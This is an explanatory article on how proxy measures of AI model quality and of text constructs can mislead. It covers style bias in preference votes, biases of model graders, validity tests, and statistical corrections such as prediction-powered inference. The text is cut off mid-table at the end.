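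An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after allowing for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. This would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 54%. The increase in odds fell to 11% when the researchers also allowed for length and vocabulary, because longer answers tend to contain more bold text. Greater length was associated with 8% higher odds.

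Suppose A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and A's answers always have two standard deviations more bold text than B's. If each standard deviation multiplies the odds by 1.19, adjusting for bold text lowers them to $3/1.19^2 \approx 2.1$ to 1. A's expected share of the votes falls from 75% to 68%.

Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. When the researchers also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

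It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Bold text may win votes that an answer doesn't deserve, or better models may organise their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment removes credit they deserve. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven measures of ability that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, although every difference could be due to chance. An experiment that changed only the formatting would be a better test. In the meantime, the researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

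People may also vote for answers that agree with them. If someone asks whether their business plan is sound and prefers the answer that praises it, the site counts that vote like any other. Neither Fradkin and colleagues nor Zilinskas and colleagues measured this effect, and adjusting for style wouldn't remove it.

### How votes relate to correctness

Fradkin and colleagues had a language model grade the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. They then estimated how an average user would choose between two answers that were otherwise alike:

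| Difference between the answers | How often the first one wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |

People usually reject an answer that is badly wrong, but a few errors hurt its chances less than being short does. By these estimates, an answer with an accuracy of 7 would have about a 52% chance of beating a perfectly accurate one that is one standard deviation shorter.

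The votes are from 2024 and 2025, and the models on the site have improved a lot since then. This may have made votes less informative about accuracy, because when most answers are nearly correct, more comparisons are like the one between 10 and 7, where accuracy matters least.

The link between votes and accuracy could be stronger than it appears in these figures, because the grader makes mistakes too. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model grade a sample of the answers. When they grouped the grades into low, medium and high, the two models agreed on an estimated 81% of answers.

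### Grades from another model

Developers use models as graders because they are much cheaper than people and can grade answers that a simple program can't. The literal question is: *What grade does this model give this answer when it sees this rubric, with the answers in this order?*

Developers usually check a grader by comparing it with people. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it:

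$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the model and a person each accept 90% of answers. If they chose at random, they would agree $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is $(0.88-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.33$, which is much less impressive.

Kappa can't detect a bias that both graders share. By Fradkin and colleagues' estimate, a program that always chose the longer of two otherwise similar answers would agree with 60% of voters when the lengths differed by one standard deviation, even though it checked no facts. A model trained on people's preferences could learn the same bias toward longer answers.

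Agreement between models does not show that they are right, because they can make the same mistakes. Kelly and colleagues had two models classify the causes of wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. The models agreed on 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81, but no one checked their labels against a full set of human ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a case in which about 96% of language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer on the errors that Jev, a specialised grading model, made most confidently.

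Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of using several graders. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right only 82% of the time, barely better than one grader.

### Answer order, length and a model's own style

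Researchers test model graders for bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the grade, most easily the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts after a swap, and the stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that a preference for one position has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested. These results may be compatible, since a grader that can't decide between two answers may change its verdict without generally favouring either position.

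Swapping the order of the two answers is still worth doing because it identifies unreliable verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four graders with a set of reference answers. The graders were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the swap did not change their verdict, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did, which is about chance. A developer can show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

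Model graders' preference for long answers has lasted longer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of the 2026 language models. But graders' tastes differ from people's. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that the gap between people's judgements and those of seven model graders on Arena varied with answer length and the amount of bold text.

A model may give its own answers higher grades because it favours them or because they are better. To separate the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's grades for its own answers with trusted reference grades. A model might give its own answers an average of 8 and other models' answers an average of 6. If the reference grades for its own answers average 7.5, its bias is 0.5 points, not 2.

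Models differ widely in how they rate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared these ratings with those of other graders and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no sign that GPT-OSS-120b favoured its own summaries, but it could test only that model, and the study was too small to detect a slight bias.

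Writing style may explain much of models' preference for their own work, where that preference exists. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to grade sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so style couldn't reveal who had picked them. The models didn't favour their own sets when these were unlabelled. When labels named an author, they gave higher grades to sets labelled as their own and lower grades to the rest, even if the labels were false. Hiding the names is therefore an easy precaution, but models may still favour a familiar style.

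### What to write next to each number

A good description names the questions, the conditions, and the people or model that judged the answers. The votes and grades in this table are invented.

| Number | Wording it supports | Wording that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single-try accuracy | "GPT-6.2 Astra gave correct answers 97.8% of the time on *Humanity's First Exam*, at the highest reasoning setting tested." | "GPT-6.2 Astra answers 98% of simple questions correctly." |
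| Accuracy on repeated tries | "It had a 92.4% chance, on average, of getting all 16 answers right in a group of four similar questions." | "It is more reliable than a person." |
| Preference votes | "Among visitors who chose a winner, 75% preferred model A's answer to model B's." | "A is more accurate than B." |
| Style-adjusted rating | "A is still ahead of B after an adjustment for length and formatting." | "A's answers have better content." |
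| Model-given grade | "Using this rubric, grader G preferred A's answer in both orders for 60% of the prompts." | "A's answers are better" or "People would prefer A." |

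## How to test whether a proxy tracks its target

People who rely on a proxy need evidence that it tracks its target and not something else that often accompanies the target. Psychologists have names for the main kinds of evidence, and Li and colleagues turn them into a series of tests for text-based measures.

| Test | Question | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the score stay the same when something irrelevant changes? | Reliability |
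| Agreement | Does it match an independent measure of the target? | Convergent validity |
| Separation | Is it distinct from the nuisance factors? | Discriminant validity |
| Added information | Does it reveal more about the target than the nuisance factors do? | Incremental validity |
| Known groups | Does it differ between groups that clearly differ on the target? | Known-groups validity |
| Later outcomes | Does it predict what the target should predict, and not what it shouldn't? | Predictive validity |

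Stability comes first because it is easy to test, and an unstable score makes the later results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues consider separation and added information the most revealing. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, point out that psychologists wouldn't publish a questionnaire without a range of such tests, yet they usually validate text models only by checking whether the models predict human labels.

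Suppose a hospital uses a language model to score the urgency of patients' messages from 0 to 10. The target is whether the patient needs care within a day. Before calculating anything, the staff should read some messages with high, low and middling scores. This can reveal that the score lacks *content validity*, meaning that it misses part of what it is meant to measure. For instance, messages about chest pain may get high scores while messages describing signs of a stroke get low ones.

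### Stability under harmless changes

The hospital changes something that shouldn't affect the scores, such as the wording of the instruction or the version of the model, and scores the same messages again. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores may not reveal a shift. If the new wording adds 2 points to every score, the correlation is still 1, but many more messages pass a cutoff of 7.

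The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) for absolute agreement counts such shifts as errors. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}+\sigma^2_{\text{versions}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

If the variance between messages is 4 and the two versions differ by a constant 2 points, the variance between versions is 2 and the ICC is $4/(4+2)=0.67$. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC of 0.75 is good and 0.90 is excellent.

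How stable a proxy looks depends on what the tester changes. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.994 across five runs of a language model on the same texts, but repeated runs test only the model's randomness. Changing the instruction can have a much larger effect. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which a model found moral concerns about authority 96% more often than people did. After the researchers added worked examples to the instruction, the model found them 38% less often than people did.

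A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) found that AMALIA, a Portuguese language model, labeled text consistently for a moral construct concerning authority but often misapplied the construct. Readers attributed 78% of its unanimous false positives to superficial causes, such as general moral outrage near a mention of an authority figure.

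### Agreement with an independent measure

The hospital next compares the scores with another measure of urgency, such as ratings by nurses who haven't seen the scores. It would usually calculate a correlation with a margin of error.

Errors in the ratings limit how high the correlation can be. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the observed correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability of score}\times\text{reliability of ratings}}.$$

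If the true correlation were 0.8, the score's reliability 0.9 and the ratings' reliability 0.6, the hospital would observe a correlation of only $0.8\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6}=0.59$. It therefore needs at least two nurses to rate some of the same messages to tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor score or inconsistent ratings.

Researchers often don't check the standard they compare a proxy with. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed how social scientists check measures they produce with language models. The most common check, used in 22 papers, was to compare them with a supposedly better measure of the same construct. Five papers didn't report how well their human annotators agreed with each other. Seven used an existing tool, such as a program that counts emotional words, as the standard, and most of these didn't check whether the tool worked for their task.

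### Why agreement with human labels is not enough

People and a model can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of the four kinds of message below and has learned which ones were urgent by phoning each patient. The nurses see only the text. They notice some signs of urgency but also tend to assume that a long message is serious. The model's score depends only on length.

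| Message | Score flags it | Nurse flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Long, urgent | 90% | 95% |
| Long, not urgent | 90% | 65% |
| Short, urgent | 10% | 35% |
| Short, not urgent | 10% | 5% |

Suppose that within each row, the score's flags and the nurses' flags are unrelated. The score then flags exactly half of the urgent messages and half of the others, so it is useless for finding urgent ones. Across all messages, however, its flags still agree with the nurses' flags 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the correlation is 0.48, which many researchers would call a fairly strong result.

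Message length produces the entire 0.48 correlation between the score's flags and the nurses' flags. Length correlates at 0.8 with the score's flags and at 0.6 with the nurses' flags, and $0.8\times0.6=0.48$. Among long messages alone, or short messages alone, the two sets of flags are uncorrelated. Collecting more nurses' ratings would only make the estimate of 0.48 more precise.

Pita gives a real example, a study by Matz and colleagues of speed-dating transcripts. ChatGPT and human raters judged how attracted the daters were to each other. The model's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. (Exchanging contact details is itself a proxy for attraction, since people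 may do it to be polite.)

### Separation from nuisance factors and added information

To catch a problem like the one with length, the hospital lists the nuisance factors $Z_k$ in advance and fits two kinds of regression. One predicts the score from the nuisance factors:

$$\hat{C}_i=\alpha+\sum_k\gamma_k Z_{k,i}+\varepsilon_i.$$

$R^2$, the share of the score's variance that features such as length explain, shows how much of the score someone could reproduce without measuring the target. In the example, length alone explains $0.8^2=64\%$ of the variance in the score's flags.

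A high $R^2$ is a warning but doesn't prove that the score is bad. Patients in serious trouble may really write longer messages, so a perfect measure of urgency would also correlate with length. The other regression therefore asks whether the score adds anything. The hospital predicts a trusted label $L$ from the nuisance factors alone, then from the nuisance factors and the score together:

$$L_i=\alpha+\beta\,\hat{C}_i+\sum_k\delta_k Z_{k,i}+u_i.$$

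If adding the score to the nuisance factors improves predictions for new messages, the score contains information about the label that those factors lack. In the example, adding the score doesn't improve predictions at all, whether the label is the nurses' flag or the result of the phone call.

This rules out only the listed nuisance factors. If the nurses and the model both overreact to exclamation marks, but exclamation marks aren't listed, the score will seem to add information. The result of the phone call is a better label because it is less likely to share the model's mistakes.

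The hospital should also check whether the score's errors depend on who wrote the message. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of 19 labels, the errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed, such as whether they were refugees. These errors were large enough to create a difference between groups where the interviews had none. A model the researchers trained on human labels had this problem with only one label.

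### Gratitude in GoEmotions

Li and colleagues tried three of the tests on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They looked only at gratitude. They scored each comment by using its embedding to estimate the probability that its human labels included gratitude.

The stability test compared eight ways of scoring the same 2,000 comments. These were every combination of two similar embedding models, two methods of combining word vectors into one comment vector, and text with or without capital letters and punctuation. The intraclass correlation was 0.85, so about 15% of the variance came from the choice of version and other inconsistencies. Averaging all eight versions would raise the reliability to 0.98.

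For the other two tests, the nuisance factors were style (length, capital letters, and question and exclamation marks) and topic. Style explained 2% of the variance in the score, and topic explained 78%. The two together explained barely more than topic alone.

The researchers used the AUC to measure how much information the score added to the nuisance factors. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grateful comment ranks above a randomly chosen other comment. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The nuisance factors alone had an AUC of 0.966, and adding the score raised it to 0.983, which halved the share of pairs in the wrong order from 3.4% to 1.7%.

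The 78% is weaker evidence that the score mostly measures topic than it is usually taken to be, because Li and colleagues built their measure of topic from the words in each comment, including "thanks". Controlling for that word also controls for much of gratitude itself. *GoEmotions* (2020), which introduced the dataset, found a strong link between "thanks" and the gratitude label, and found that people tended to agree most about emotions with such telltale words.

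The AUC of 0.966 supports this explanation. Knowing only that a comment is about football or cooking wouldn't help identify grateful comments nearly so well, so the "topic" factor must contain a lot of information about gratitude. The separation test therefore shows that the score responds to much the same information as a count of words, but not whether it confuses gratitude with any particular subject.

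The rise to 0.983 shows that the embedding adds information about the human labels that the word counts lack, perhaps from the context of a word. However, the labels may share the score's mistakes, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error.

A better test would measure topic by the forum where a comment appeared, or leave expressions of thanks out of the word counts. It would also include sarcastic thanks and sincere gratitude phrased differently, such as "You saved my week". For example, Li and colleagues list an insult that began "Yeah thank you", which the score wrongly marked as grateful. They also list a comment that began "Daily would be great, but" as one the score missed, though it doesn't look grateful, so the human label may be wrong.

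### Known groups and later outcomes

In a known-groups test, the hospital chooses groups of messages whose urgency isn't in doubt and compares the groups' average scores. Suppose messages from patients admitted the same day average 7, requests for repeat prescriptions average 3, and the standard deviation within each group is 2. The difference is 2 standard deviations, which is very large.

This test is easy to pass. Requests for repeat prescriptions are also short and contain drug names, so a score that tracked either feature would separate the groups. A harder test would compare urgent and non-urgent messages of similar length about similar symptoms. Li and colleagues also recommend including borderline cases, because a score can separate the extremes and still be useless near the cutoff where people make decisions.

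The last test is whether the score predicts a later outcome. Low and colleagues, for example, used the first quarter of a crisis counselling conversation to predict whether the counsellor would judge the person to be at imminent risk of suicide. The counsellor's judgement is still a proxy, but it draws on the whole conversation.

The hospital could check whether urgent messages come before emergency visits for illness. It should also choose a *control outcome* that urgency shouldn't predict, such as an emergency visit after a car accident in which the patient was a passenger. Suppose a score one standard deviation higher goes with 40% higher odds of a visit for illness, but also 35% higher odds of a visit after an accident. The score would then probably reflect how readily people go to hospital, or how close they live to one, as well as how ill they are.

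The hospital should collect these outcomes before nurses start to act on the scores, because early treatment can prevent the visits.

### Coston's test for predicting the wrong outcome

The separation test leaves a practical question open, which is how much overlap with a nuisance factor is too much. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, replaces a fixed limit with a comparison. A score fails if it predicts an outcome that it shouldn't predict at least as well as the outcomes that it should. The test has five steps:

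1. Choose one or more *permissible outcomes*, which are reasonable proxies for the target, and an *impermissible outcome*, such as gender. All of them must have two values, such as pass and fail.
2. Set some cases aside and use them to *calibrate* the score to each outcome separately. This means fitting a curve, $P(y=1)=1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, that converts the score $s$ into a probability of that outcome.
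3. For each remaining case, calculate the prediction error, or *loss*, for every outcome. One common choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the calibrated score gave to what actually happened.
4. Compare the losses within each case. With one permissible outcome, test whether the loss for the impermissible outcome tends to be higher. With several, rank all the losses for each case and test whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank worse than it would by chance.
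5. If it does, the verdict is "discriminant". Otherwise the verdict is "indiscriminant".

A "discriminant" verdict is evidence that the score predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. The procedure is designed to limit the chance of a false "discriminant" verdict, usually to 5%. An "indiscriminant" verdict is inconclusive because the score may predict the impermissible outcome just as well, or there may be too few cases to show that it doesn't. Coston recommends collecting more data first. If the verdict doesn't change, developers should reconsider the training label and the purpose of the prediction rather than adjust the model repeatedly until it passes.

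The test doesn't require anyone to observe the target, but it works only if the permissible outcomes reflect the target better than the impermissible one does. The version with several permissible outcomes averages ranks, so a score can pass even if it predicts one of those outcomes worse than it predicts the impermissible one. Testing each permissible outcome separately would reveal this.

### The law school example

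Coston applied the test to models that used law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible ones were gender and race, with race recorded only as white or non-white. The table shows how well the simplest model predicted each outcome before calibration.

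| Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Final grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Gender | 0.50 |
| Race | 0.89 |

The model passed the test for gender. Of the four outcomes compared, gender had the highest loss for 46% of students and the lowest for only 2%. The model failed for race, which had the lowest loss for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed, although the correlation between its predictions and race was only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the simplest model.

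Without calibration, both models would have passed the test for race. The uncalibrated predictions were probabilities of above-median grades, so they averaged around 50%, while 93% of the students in the data were white. This made them poor predictions of race even if they contained plenty of information about it.

But calibration doesn't make the losses fully comparable, because an outcome that is nearly always the same is easy to predict. Suppose the score were a random number. After calibration, it would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The loss for race would be $-\ln 0.93=0.07$ for every white student, and the loss for grades would be $-\ln 0.5=0.69$ for everyone. Race would have the lower loss for 93% of students, even though the score contained no information about race.

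Coston's results for family income show the same problem. The model could hardly identify the roughly 8% of students in the highest income category (its AUC was 0.54). Yet for 92% of students, the same share that fell outside that category, the loss was lower for income than for grades. The verdict was again "indiscriminant".

The verdict on race is weak evidence because a random score would have received it too. The AUC of 0.89 is a better reason for concern because it doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. A fairer test might compare how much the score improves on the loss of a constant guess, such as 93% for everyone. The gender result is more convincing because men and women were more evenly represented, the AUC was no better than chance, and the model also passed when Coston ran the test with a single permissible outcome.

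### What the test leaves out

Coston also tested COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants. The permissible outcome was a new arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The score did not pass the test for age, so the test gave no evidence that COMPAS does more than identify young defendants. But defendants under 25 were a minority, so the problem with lopsided outcomes may also affect this comparison.

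For race, the p-value was 0.0255. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Coston ran two tests and used a correction that lowered the first threshold to 0.025. The p-value missed it by 0.0005, so a slightly different sample could have reversed the result.

Even a clear pass would have shown only that COMPAS predicts arrests better than it predicts race. It wouldn't have shown that arrests measure crime well, or that the score works for detained defendants, who aren't in the data. Coston presents the test as one check among several, and a score that passes can still be unfair or unsuitable for use.

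### Rebuilding a text from its label

Hansen (2026) proposes a test for cases where there is no trusted measure to compare with, in the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*. If a label captures something important about a text, a language model given the label should be able to write a similar text.

Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as "negative". The model writes 100 passages with a negative tone, following a short description of the original's subject, length and style. The researcher calculates the average cosine similarity between these passages and the original. To find out what value to expect, the researcher repeats the calculation many times with a newly generated negative passage in place of the original. If the original's average falls in the lowest 5% of these results, the researcher rejects the label.

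The model has to meet two conditions first. When it labels its own generated texts, it should nearly always recover the label it started from (Hansen requires 90%). Texts that it writes from different labels should also differ clearly.

In a trial on five short financial texts, simple sentiment labels (positive, neutral or negative) passed every time, but by small margins. The passage from the bank's report had an average similarity of 0.623, just above the cutoff of 0.620. A five-point scale worked less well. When the model wrote texts that were "mostly negative" and then labelled them, it chose "mostly negative" again only 5% to 7% of the time. This shows, without any hand labelling, that the model can't use the scale consistently.

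Hansen then compared the test with human labels on two sets of 100 sentences from financial news. For sentences on which the human annotators had all agreed, the test accepted 82% of the model's labels, and 92% matched the human ones. For sentences on which the annotators had disagreed more, the figures were 68% and 65%. However, the test and the human labels often differed on individual sentences. When the model chose "positive" and people chose "neutral", the test accepted the model's label about half the time. Hansen suggests that the model detected implications for share prices that people had missed, which may be true but can't be shown by the test.

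There are three reasons for doubt:

- Cosine similarity may not reflect the label. As the reversed medical instructions showed, two texts can have a high cosine and opposite meanings. For the news sentences, Hansen also gave the model the original sentence as a guide to style and topic, which makes the new texts similar to it whatever their sentiment.
- The check that different labels produce different texts is too easy to pass. Its cutoff comes from generating more texts with the same two labels and comparing them again, so the cutoff rises with the similarity that it is supposed to limit. In the five-point trial, "negative" and "positive" versions of the bank passage had a similarity of 0.57 and a cutoff of 0.59. "Negative" and "mostly negative" versions had a similarity of 0.64 and a cutoff of 0.68. Comparing texts with different labels against texts with the same label would be a stricter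 check.
- Hansen acknowledges that one kind of error can pass every step. If a model labels positive texts "negative" and negative texts "positive", and makes the same swap when it writes, the new texts will match the originals.

Hansen considers a complete swap very unlikely, which is reasonable for sentiment. A swap is more plausible for an obscure construct that the model misunderstands in the same way when reading and writing. The method can help researchers discard bad instructions and scales before they pay for human labels, but it can't replace those labels because it only tests whether a model is consistent with itself.

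### Splitting a construct into components

Pita's method, *grain calibration*, is meant to show how a model arrives at a label. The researcher splits a construct into yes-or-no questions based on the theory behind it. The model answers each question separately and quotes the words that support its answer, and a written rule combines the answers.

One of Pita's examples is "care", a concept from a psychological theory of morality. A text expresses care only if it refers to suffering or vulnerability, someone's welfare is at stake, and the writer takes a moral position on it. The texts in this table are invented.

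| Text | Suffering or vulnerability? | Someone's welfare at stake? | Moral position? | Care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody should leave a dog chained up in this heat." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The patient has two broken ribs." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Losing that match was agony, and the referee was a disgrace." | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A model that reacts only to words about pain would label all three texts as care. A researcher with only a single overall label would see two errors but not their cause.

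The rule is usually a logistic regression that gives each answer a weight. Researchers fit the weights to human annotators' labels, then compare the weights with the theory. If the question about suffering has a large weight and the other two have almost none, the rule is relying on vocabulary. In that case, the researchers rewrite the questions and refit the rule. They should also look for questions whose answers nearly always match, because the theory may separate two things that the model can't distinguish.

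This method also needs human labels, because the weights come from them. If the annotators also react mainly to words about pain, the fitted rule will have the same flaw. A model can also take a shortcut on each smaller question, and a quotation shows only that supporting words exist, not that the model used them. Pita presents no new data, so it isn't yet clear whether the method measures better than a single well-written instruction. The method's main advantage is that critics can see which component they disagree with.

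The method also needs a theory that specifies the components. It doesn't test whether that theory is correct, and it doesn't suit constructs that researchers develop from the data.

### Reporting every measure that passes

When several measures are plausible and none can be checked directly, researchers can use the indirect tests to narrow the choice. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, a set of lecture slides, write the tests as inequalities. A measure $m$ has to satisfy conditions such as

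$$\text{Corr}(m,Z)\ge c,\qquad |\text{Corr}(m,W)|\le d,\qquad \frac{\bar{m}_1-\bar{m}_0}{\sigma_m}\ge\delta,$$

where $Z$ is something the construct should be related to, $W$ is something it should be distinct from, and $\bar{m}_1$ and $\bar{m}_0$ are the averages for two groups that should differ. The researcher keeps every measure that meets all the conditions and reports the range of conclusions they lead to.

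Suppose an economist uses three measures of trust to estimate a policy's effect on trust, and gets 0.10, 0.30 and −0.05 standard deviations. The third measure has a correlation of 0.7 with income, above the limit of 0.3 the economist had set, so the economist drops it. The economist should then report an effect between 0.10 and 0.30, with a margin of error around the range, instead of choosing the larger number.

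The result depends on the limits. If the economist had allowed a correlation of 0.75 with income, the range would have included zero. Researchers therefore need to justify the limits from theory or earlier evidence, preferably before they see the effects. They also need some confidence in $Z$ and $W$, which have measurement errors of their own. Dell and Rambachan note that this checking can't go on forever. They recommend using a few conditions based on well-accepted measures, at least some made by a different method, rather than a long list of doubtful ones.

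## Correcting an estimate with a small sample of direct measurements

A proxy can pass most of these tests and still give a wrong total. But if people record the primary measure for a small random sample of cases, they can estimate the error in the total and correct for it.

In this invented example, a social media company wants to know what share of last month's posts were harassment. A classifier checks a million randomly chosen posts and flags 12% of them. Reviewers then label another 1,000 random posts, which the classifier also checks. These posts are the paired sample.

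| | Reviewers flag it | Reviewers don't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Classifier doesn't flag it | 10 | 860 | 870 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

### Why an accurate classifier can give a wrong total

The classifier agrees with the reviewers on 93% of the posts, but it flags 13% of them, while the reviewers flag 8%. It makes 60 false alarms and 10 misses, so its count is 50 too high. A classifier with 40 mistakes of each kind would be slightly less accurate (92%) but would get the total right.

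Running the classifier on more posts doesn't correct its estimate. The usual margin of error for its 12% is 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 posts and 0.06 points with a million, but both intervals are centred on the same wrong number, so the larger sample only makes the company more confident in it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Let $Y=1$ if the reviewers would flag a post and $f=1$ if the classifier flags it. The average of $Y$ is the average of $f$ plus the average difference between them:

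$$E[Y]=E[f]+E[Y-f].$$

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate $E[f]$ from the $N$ cases without labels and $E[Y-f]$ from the $n$ cases in the paired sample:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)=12\%+(8\%-13\%)=7\%.$$

The estimate is lower than the reviewers' 8% because the paired sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged posts (13%) than the million (12%).

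This works on average for any classifier, however bad, as long as the paired sample is random and the classifier wasn't trained on the same 1,000 labels. If it was, it would make fewer mistakes on those posts than on others, and the correction would be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows this with house prices predicted from satellite images, where reusing the training data produced intervals that were too narrow. A team with few labels can instead split them into groups and check each group with a model trained on the others.

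*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula for averages since the 1970s. Mozer also warns about comparing groups whose prediction errors differ. If the classifier's figure is 8 points too high for one group and 2 points too high for another, subtracting the average error of 5 points from both leaves a false gap of 6 points. Each group needs its own correction and enough labels to estimate it.

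### When the proxy saves labels

The corrected estimate has two sources of random error:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

With a million posts, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the paired sample. The mistakes in the table give $\text{Var}(Y-f)=0.07-0.05^2=0.0675$, so the margin of error is 1.6 points and the interval runs from about 5.4% to 8.6%. The reviewers' labels alone have a variance of $0.08\times0.92=0.0736$, which gives a margin of 1.7 points, so the classifier barely narrows the interval even though it is accurate.

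The next table compares it with two other classifiers. The last column shows how many labels the company would need to get the same margin without a classifier.

| Mistakes in 1,000 posts | Agreement with reviewers | Margin of error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms, 10 misses | 98% | 0.9 points | 3,700 |
| 60 false alarms, 10 misses | 93% | 1.6 points | 1,090 |
| 70 false alarms, 20 misses | 91% | 1.8 points | 840 |

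Using the classifier with 91% agreement makes the estimate worse than leaving it out. Song and colleagues show that when only a small share of the data is labelled, a proxy $f$ improves the estimate only if $\text{Var}(f)<2\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)$. The proxy must vary with the reviewers' labels $Y$ enough to make up for the noise it adds.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the proxy a weight, $\lambda$. In the example, the estimate becomes

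$$8\%+\lambda(12\%-13\%).$$

Setting the weight to 0 leaves out the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best weight is roughly $\text{Cov}(Y,f)/\text{Var}(f)$, which is 0.53 for the classifier with 93% agreement. That weight gives an estimate of 7.5% with a margin of 1.3 points. Getting the same margin from labels alone would take about 1,740 of them instead of 1,000. With its own best weight, even the classifier with 91% agreement narrows the margin.

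The company has to estimate the weight from the same labels, so with a very small sample the weighted method can still do worse than labels alone. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats labels alone only if the correlation between proxy and primary measure exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. This threshold is about 0.03 with 1,000 labels and 0.2 with 27.

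### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to relate a label to another variable, for example to find out whether new accounts post more harassment than old ones. Classification errors can shrink or reverse such differences, as they did with sentiment scores. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the automatic labels were 90% accurate, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

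Their method, design-based supervised learning, corrects every case before running the regression:

1. Choose the cases that experts will label at random, and record each case's chance of selection, $\pi$. The chances can differ, but none can be zero.
2. Train a model to predict the expert label from the automatic label and other information. Its prediction for a case is $g$, and it must not have learned from that case's own label.
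3. Replace each outcome with

$$\tilde Y=g+\frac{R}{\pi}(Y-g),$$

where $R=1$ if an expert labelled the case and 0 otherwise.

4. Run the regression on $\tilde Y$.

Suppose that experts label one post in 100, so $\pi=0.01$, and that the model gives a certain kind of post a 30% chance of being harassment. An unlabelled post keeps the value 0.3. A labelled post gets $0.3+100\times0.7=70.3$ if the expert flags it and $0.3-100\times0.3=-29.7$ otherwise. These values make no sense for a single post, but averaging them with the unlabelled posts gives the right rate. If experts would flag 40% of such posts, the labelled ones average $0.4\times70.3+0.6\times(-29.7)=10.3$. With 99 unlabelled posts at 0.3 for each labelled one, the overall average is $(10.3+29.7)/100=0.40$, which is the experts' rate rather than the model's 30%.

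Egami and colleagues tested the method by estimating how common each category was in sets of about 500 texts, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2 and 100 expert labels. The table shows typical errors (root mean squared errors) in percentage points for three of the tasks.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model's labels alone | Expert labels alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
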